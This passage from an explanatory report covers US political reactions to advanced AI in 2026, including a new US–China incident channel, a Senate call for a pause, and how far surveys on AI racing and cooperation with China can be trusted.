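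A week after the House letter, the two governments announced an incident channel. This was close to one of the letter's requests, but the letter probably had little influence on it. American negotiators proposed an alert system that same weekend, in trade talks that must have taken more than a day or two to prepare.

Congress had still not voted on any of this by early December. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate floor speech and again demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026).

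### Public opinion

At the panel, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by his own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. The other 95% may include people who were unsure. The survey also doesn't cover China, and people who dislike the race could still want to win it.

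In a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% a year earlier. The question did not mention AI, so the result is only a rough guide to how voters would judge an AI agreement. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept slower American progress on AI if China slowed down too, and whether their answer would change if nobody could verify the slowdown.
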